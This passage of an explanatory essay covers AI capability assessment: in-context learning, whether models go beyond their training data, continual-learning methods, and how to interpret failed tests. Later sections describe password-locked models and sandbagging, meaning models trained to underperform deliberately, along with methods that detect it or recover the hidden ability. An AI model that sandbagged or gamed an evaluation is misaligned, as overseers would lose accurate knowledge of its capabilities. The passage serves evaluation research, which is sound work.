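Researchers have trained networks on a task much like the one Byrnes describes. In a method called algorithm distillation, they run a reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and record everything it does, from its first poor attempts until it stops improving. They then train a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Researchers use the term in-context reinforcement learning when a transformer whose weights are frozen improves at a new task as its record of actions and rewards grows.

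Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, cite an early success with a transformer on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The best machines in the test were the opposite of those in training, but the transformer still improved with experience, so it cannot simply have memorised which machines were good.

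Wang and colleagues studied how a frozen network can do this. Their example is temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that will follow from it. After each step, the method corrects its estimate V:

new V(now) = V(now) + α · [reward + γ · V(next) − V(now)]

The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. With suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer makes one round of these corrections. The estimates are in the activations, so they can change while the weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues proved that these weights are among the best possible solutions to the training problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced them in experiments.

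They also proved that the error disappears as the number of layers grows without limit, but real networks have a limited number. If a situation repeats forever and gives a reward of 1 each time, with γ = 0.99, the correct value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. With α = 1 and a starting estimate of zero, the estimate is 1 after one layer, 1.99 after two and 2.97 after three. A network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, would reach only about 62. With γ = 0.5, the correct value is 2, and the estimate is within 0.002 of it after ten layers.

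Frozen weights can therefore contain a learning algorithm, but in this construction the number of layers limits how many updates the algorithm can make in one pass. The transformer also estimates the value of a fixed way of behaving and does not look for a better one.

Byrnes thinks papers on algorithm distillation often confuse learning how to learn with copying what the teacher discovered. To tell them apart, researchers could cut off the teacher's records before the teacher has finished learning and see whether the transformer overtakes it. One participant thought a published graph showed a transformer doing this, but later conceded that the transformer had probably trained on much better play than the graph included.

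Another participant trained a small network on 50-step records of a simple bandit algorithm and found that it kept learning until step 100, so it had evidently picked up some of the learning method. But this algorithm only has to store how often it has tried each option and the average reward from each, whereas a deep Q-network has to store all its weights. A frozen network may be able to keep a short summary of its experience in its activations long before it can simulate another large network learning.

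### Agents that keep notes

Agents that can save files do not have to keep everything in their activations, but the form of their notes matters. In the experiments with esoteric languages, reusable code helped several agents a great deal, while written advice barely helped. An agent can run a saved function without working out the method again, but it has to understand written advice each time it reads it. The result fits Byrnes's view of notes, but it also shows that an agent can accumulate useful abilities without changing its weights.

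Notes written in ordinary language have had mixed results. On CL-bench, notes from practice tasks helped GPT-5.1 but made almost no difference to four open models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model's context can hold only a limited number of notes. It also argues that models often learn a new task well within one context, but that nobody has found a universal way to carry what they learned into other contexts.

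To test whether an agent learns from its notes, an assessor can give two copies of it the same series of new problems and the same token budget, and delete one copy's notes after every problem. If the notes contain only answers, they will help only with repeated problems. If they contain something more general, the copy that keeps its notes should increasingly outperform the other as the series goes on. A third copy with notes from an unrelated subject would show whether any gain comes merely from having more text to read.

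### Can models go beyond their training data?

Some critics make a broader claim than Byrnes does. In December 2024, before most of today's reasoning models, Lee (2024), in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience*, wrote that language models seemed incapable of learning new concepts at inference time. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that these models cannot generate valid scientific data outside their training distribution. In their theory, a task is out of reach if it meets any of three conditions:

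- It requires extrapolation beyond the convex hull of the training data, which is the region that contains every training example and every point between them.
- It requires causal reasoning that is not encoded in the correlations the model has learned.
- It requires information from after the training data ends.

Kimuya and colleagues tested the theory on an electrical short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a language model to write scripts to generate measurements, and compared the results with a real experiment. Even when the model had the full experimental procedure, all the generated voltages were below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the circuit behaves nonlinearly. The generated data also fitted the equation for resistance almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with 0.006 ohms in the real data. Real instruments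 have independent errors, so the close fit suggests that the script calculated one quantity from the others.

The experiment is a good reason not to use invented data in place of measurements, but one circuit cannot establish a limit on every language model. A physicist who had never used the apparatus could not write down its measurement errors either. The convex hull of the training data is also a poor boundary for what a model can do. When data has many dimensions, nearly every new example lies outside the hull of even a large training set, including examples that models handle easily. A user can often get around the third condition by putting the new information into the context.

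Mathematics is a better test, because the solution to an open problem cannot be in the training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

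Six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Many people considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that the Lean community certified it within a day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

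Leech and colleagues class most of OpenAI's 372 results as general proofs and count 78 (21%) as counterexamples. The models therefore did more than search for counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases.

Models can therefore go beyond their training data in the sense that they can find something new. Someone could object that every proof only combines known axioms and rules, but that applies equally to proofs by human mathematicians.

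### New results and new concepts

Some new theorems can be proved without new concepts. For others, much of the achievement lies in finding the definitions that make the theorem easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) describes a favourite theorem of this second kind. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier.

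Roman Sauer commented on OpenAI's proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses. Sauer has often used a trick that replaces a manifold (a space that may be curved and have many dimensions) with a related object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the same trick to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". The concept behind the trick was not new, but the model had applied it where nobody had before, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

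Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, and expects mathematicians to do many new things with these ideas if they come to understand them. This was an early impression, written within days of OpenAI's release. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the collection, points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be. The release provides little evidence about that ability, because the model worked on problems people had already posed.

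In an account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces the proof to an argument by Stepanov. That argument settles a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to work in. It relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function is zero at the same point, and the whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

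Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different approaches that had worked together in a toy setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. New ideas from Fourier analysis led them to consider theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one kind of mathematical object into another. They wanted to apply the lifts one after another, with each imitating some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which means about 1,000 lifts when X is a million and no limit as X grows. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as this one.

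Most of the ingredients were existing mathematics, but the long chain seems to be a new idea. It will take time to establish whether it becomes a concept that helps with other problems. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, who said shortly after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also reports Terence Tao's argument that mathematicians should put more effort into digesting proofs, including finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

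Some critics think that such proofs miss the purpose of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only a residue. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and learn from. These views concern what people gain from mathematics and do not show that the model lacked new concepts, since a proof that nobody has understood may still contain some.

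The results weaken one of Byrnes's supporting points, that mathematicians had not yet seen language models produce useful new conceptual frameworks. They do not refute his main argument, because the models had learned much of the relevant mathematics in training. The length of the Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with that argument. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the written explanation at more than 250,000 pages. These must contain a vast number of intermediate results that were not in the training data, and later parts of the proof depend on earlier ones. So a system built around Claude could build extensively on new results of its own.

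Byrnes could answer that this system had help from Lean and from Alpöge. Lean can confirm that a step is correct even if the model does not understand the whole proof. Byrnes made the same point about an earlier mathematical system, noting that people made progress in mathematics for centuries without proof checkers. Alpöge guided the work with what Häggström calls "judicious and patient prompting". The proof therefore does not show what models could achieve if they worked alone for years in a field without automatic checking.

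### Better weights or more computation?

The new results could come from better training, more computation at inference, or both. For OpenAI's 372 problems, the cost suggests that training was very important. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had previously used a swarm of 10,000 agents, but they conclude that it did not use one on each of these problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that in August 2026 an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had solved ten open problems with tokens worth about $2,000 in total. Many people could have spent that much on earlier models, yet the problems had remained open.

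Each result cost more than these figures when failed attempts are included. The model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 9% of them. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent nearly eleven times as much per result, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a major theorem, but more than most users would spend on one question.

Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two causes precisely. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to the collection of reactions, had often tried to settle one of the problems with ChatGPT and guessed that the attempts failed for lack of "the newest model or enough tokens". To find out which, someone would have to run an older model with the same prompt, tools and token budget, and run the new model with a much smaller budget. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders could not repeat most of the attempts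 even if they had the model.

### Training on the problem at hand

All the methods so far leave the weights alone. Test-time training changes them briefly for a single task. Suppose a puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids, each with the grid that some hidden rule turns it into, and asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. Ordinary in-context learning puts the examples into the prompt. Test-time training also uses them as training data, in four steps:

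1. Software makes more examples by altering the originals slightly, for instance by flipping both grids in a pair.
2. A short round of training on these examples adjusts a small number of weights.
3. The model answers the question with the adjusted weights.
4. The system discards the adjustment, so the next task starts from the original model.

MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025) reports that updating models' weights after training made them up to six times as accurate as they were with in-context learning alone on two sets of very difficult problems. The gains were largest on tasks with structured patterns or completely unfamiliar kinds of data. Mehul Damani, one of the researchers, suggested that these updates might give the model a new skill.

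A sixfold gain is possible only if the original score is below 17%, so the figure is weak evidence about tasks that models already do fairly well. The method might also take five or ten minutes on a question that normally takes less than one. An assessor should therefore compare test-time training with other uses of the same time, such as repeated attempts. The system also discards the adjustment, so the model does not accumulate knowledge from one task to the next.

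### Turning a document into weights

Training on each new document would be too slow for many products. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, uses a second network to predict what the training would have done. The second network, called a hypernetwork, reads a document and immediately produces a low-rank adaptation for the main model. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected table is:

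W′ = W + BA

The tables B and A are long and narrow, so they contain far fewer numbers than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the two tables together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

Most of the computation happens at the start, when the developer trains the hypernetwork on many documents. The hypernetwork can then quickly produce a correction for a new document, and the main model can answer questions about the document without having it in its context. This could save a lot of computation if a company's staff ask thousands of questions about the same manual.

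In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one participant cited Doc-to-LoRA as evidence that language models are catching up with human learning. Byrnes replied that it is not real continual learning. Another participant asked whether much larger corrections, applied repeatedly, could eventually achieve it. The main obstacle is that the hypernetwork that generates the corrections has frozen weights. It has learned to predict useful corrections for documents like those in its training data, and a textbook on an entirely new field may be very different from them. Researchers could test this by comparing its corrections with those from ordinary training on the same textbook, using questions that require several of the new concepts at once.

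Other designs update some of their weights as they process text. Google researchers tested one, called Hope, on learning to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language made the model much worse at translating the first. When some of the network's layers could update their weights at different speeds, the model recovered nearly all of its original performance. This suggests that updating weights can help a model retain what it learns from a long text. However, translation is a weak test of learning new concepts because it depends partly on matching sentences.

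### Forgetting, cost and current products

Changing a network's weights to learn a new task can also make it lose its ability to do earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this is less serious than researchers once thought. Large pretrained models forget much less than small ones or models trained from scratch, and the knowledge behind a lost skill often remains in the network, so a little retraining can recover the skill. Today's models also go through several very different stages of training and still work, which would be impossible if forgetting were always severe.

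Developers can reduce forgetting further by mixing old examples with the new ones, updating only a small part of the weights, or penalising changes in the model's other answers. These methods protect old skills, but they do not ensure that one lesson helps with the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts usually learns the next one faster. According to the essay, this kind of cumulative learning is the weakest part of current models' continual learning.

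Context distillation is one way to make lessons last. A developer trains the model to answer without a document as it did when the document was in its context. But if the model misunderstood the document, this training also preserves the misunderstanding. To learn a field like linear algebra this way, as in Byrnes's thought experiment, the model would first have to understand the textbook or discover its own mistakes through practice.

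Most chat products now have a simpler form of memory. They save notes about the user and add them to the context of later conversations. Many coding tools do the same with files of project instructions. The weights don't change, so these memories have the same limits as other text in the context.

Some companies also update the weights regularly. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has trained its Composer model on users' coding sessions and released new versions as often as every five hours. Every user gets the same new weights, so Composer may improve at programming in general without learning how a particular company works. No leading developer seems to update a general-purpose model's weights separately for each user. Doing so would make the model more expensive to run, because servers save money by processing many users' requests together with the same weights. Developers would also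 have to decide which conversations are worth learning from and check that every update left the model's other abilities and safety training intact.

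## Deciding whether a failure shows a lasting limit

A model that fails a task might have succeeded with another prompt, a larger budget or a better scaffold, so a test score is only a lower bound on ability. A failure is therefore much weaker evidence than a success, which shows that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the capability itself. For example, to test whether a model can translate single French words, an assessor may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste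 in a French–English dictionary. A failed test shows only that the model did not exhibit the capability.

### What a hundred failures rule out

After n failures in a row, the upper bound on a model's success rate p at 95% confidence is the rate at which the chance of failing n independent attempts, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures, the bound is 2.95%. Statisticians often use the approximation 3/n, which is accurate except for very short tests.

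| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes to expect in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,589 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

Suppose a developer tests a model 100 times without a success, and users then make 10,000 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 2.95%, those attempts will produce about 295 right answers and 9,705 wrong ones. Users who can recognise a right answer are practically certain to find one. If nobody can, anyone who acts on a single answer has about a 3% chance of being right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones would pass about 97 wrong answers, so about three-quarters of the accepted answers would be right.

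Much lower rates can also matter. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of failing all 100 tests, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. The developer would need about 584,000 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts is below 5%. Few tests of long tasks could be that large. If the steps of a task are independent, an assessor can instead measure the success rate of each step and multiply the rates.

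The bound applies to repeated attempts at one problem under fixed conditions. One failed attempt at each of 100 different problems bounds only the average success rate, so the model might still reliably solve 3% of problems of that kind. If a fault in the scaffold makes every run crash, 100 failures provide no more evidence than one. A grader that rejects a fifth of correct answers raises the bound from 2.95% to 3.7%.

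### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

If a prompt never brings out an ability, more attempts with the same prompt can't reveal it, but a small amount of fine-tuning sometimes can. One worked solution is far too little to teach a model programming, so if training on it makes the model solve most problems, the ability was probably already in the weights. Talkie, by contrast, needed 100,000 records of software work to fix about 4% of the bugs in its test, so the training probably supplied much of the skill.

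To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models whose abilities they already knew. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password by fine-tuning the models.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

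The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than with the password, however many answers were used. This is a problem when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone available to write demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

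Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. In that case, the model produced so few correct solutions that training had little to reinforce.

These experiments may overstate how well fine-tuning would work on abilities hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues gave the models extra training on the tasks before hiding the skill, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a separate experiment, small networks that learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as networks that learned to hide it later.

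An assessor can test whether training recovered an existing skill or taught a new one by giving the same training to a comparison model known to lack the skill. It also helps to test both models on kinds of problems the demonstrations did not cover.

| Result of fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A large gain after a few examples, including on other kinds of problem, with no such gain in the comparison model | The ability was close at hand |
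| A slow gain over thousands of examples, similar in both models | The training taught the skill |
| No gain, despite many good demonstrations | The ability was probably absent |
| No gain, with weak demonstrations or almost no rewarded attempts | Inconclusive |

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could, either on purpose or because someone trained it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a gain from training does not prove sandbagging. This matters less to an assessor who only wants to measure ability,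 because the original score was too low in either case.

Researchers have also tried to recover hidden abilities by editing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such edit worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. However, edits did not transfer between models trained to hide an ability and models prompted to hide one. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method.

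### Measuring improvements in training compute

A correct judgment of what a system can do can become outdated without a new pretraining run, because developers keep finding better prompts, tools and forms of fine-tuning. Assessors need to know how large these improvements tend to be to decide how much margin to leave for them. The improvements are hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different advance from a ten-point gain on a knowledge test.

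Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to reach the improved score by training alone. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

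For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. Many of the estimates are lower bounds like this one because no published model had exactly the matching score.

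| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

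Most of the improvements in the survey had gains of more than a factor of 5, and any fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. But Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrower than those from more training. For example, a calculator may give a gain of a factor of 20 on arithmetic but no improvement on translation.

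In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The paper fitted a curve of test scores against training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10. They include the effect of longer reasoning at inference, which contributed about as much as the training did in the Claude models that Epoch AI examined. Around 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

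*Scale or Reason?* (2025) found much less favourable results for small models trained on another model's chains of thought. In most of its tests, giving a larger model ordinary instruction training was a better use of the same training compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-weight model with ordinary training needed only a fifth as much compute as a 3-billion-weight reasoning model to reach similar accuracy.

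Model size may also matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of training compute because some innovations help more at larger scales, so an estimate from a small model may be wrong for a frontier model.

For inference alone, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so a hundred times as much inference would be worth about 25 times as much pretraining. The paper warns against relying on such formulas because the benefit depends heavily on the task.

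### A six-month projection

An assessor can also set a margin by projecting past progress forward. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. To estimate how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months, it did the following:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points.
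2. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most reasonable variations of the method would give results below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for the two dangers it was assessing: a tenfold acceleration of AI research, and AI systems that could acquire and defend their own resources.

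METR also checked whether it had underestimated the current model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than its own. When METR removed seven faulty tasks and counted cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below the projection.

The projection assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance, but did not verify this.

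Later results suggest the margin was not very large. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above the figure for April, though it was very uncertain and concerned another company's model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. A growth rate fitted to several years of data may therefore be too low.

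### Margins and retesting at the leading developers

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold margin, but the company dropped this requirement in October 2024. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure. The 2024 policy instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. If the compute-equivalent gains above are roughly right, a single improvement could have used up a sixfold margin on some tasks.

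Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds designed to trigger a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, even if the model improves between assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI therefore tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it plans to release the weights, its tests should also include fine-tuning. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI can either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing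 another version of the framework.

The three companies also have different rules for when to assess again:

- Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after training. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks.
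- Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version again if the version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the case for its safety.
- OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new frontier models, much more capable agents, and important changes to an existing model's deployment, such as letting users fine-tune it.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that such rules depend too much on training. An agent that rewrites its own tools between assessments may become more capable without a training run that would trigger a new test. OpenAI's rules about agents and deployment cover part of this gap, but only if someone notices that the scaffold has changed.

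OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company can act before test results are clear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". OpenAI would have been wrong to assume in August that Astra was safe because the tests had not proved otherwise.

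Legal requirements now exist alongside these voluntary policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike OpenAI's voluntary policy, the framework depends on legal thresholds for training compute. A better scaffold can make a model more useful without any change in its training compute, so an assessor cannot rely on such thresholds alone to decide when to retest. A company's account of its own compliance is also no substitute for checking the code's provisions on testing and safety margins.

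### What a written verdict should record

Other people can use a verdict only if they know which system it covers and when it stops applying. The table shows a hypothetical example for a model that failed to write programs in a company's own configuration language.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | No success on any of 20 tasks; success rate on each below 3% at 95% confidence |
| Model | Exact version, test date, reasoning setting and any safety filters |
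| Budget | 100 attempts per task, with up to 2 million tokens and one hour each |
| Scaffold | Name and version, tools, memory, internet access and permissions |
| Grading | Automatic tests, plus a manual check of 50 failed attempts |
| Remedies tried | Full manual in the context, ten worked examples, and fine-tuning on 200 expert solutions |
| Remedies not tried | Reinforcement learning, and a scaffold that can write its own tools |
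| Judgement | Skill probably absent from this model; further training might add it |
| Next test | 1 June 2027, or earlier after one of the listed events |

Assessors have to name the scaffold in their verdict because a different scaffold might change the result. The next assessor can start from the list of untried remedies.

The events that call for an early retest should be specific enough to notice, such as new weights, a new tool, a tenfold increase in the token budget, permission for users to fine-tune the model, or a credible report that someone has succeeded at the task. The verdict also needs a fixed date for retesting, because outsiders may discover a better prompt or scaffold without the assessor hearing about it.
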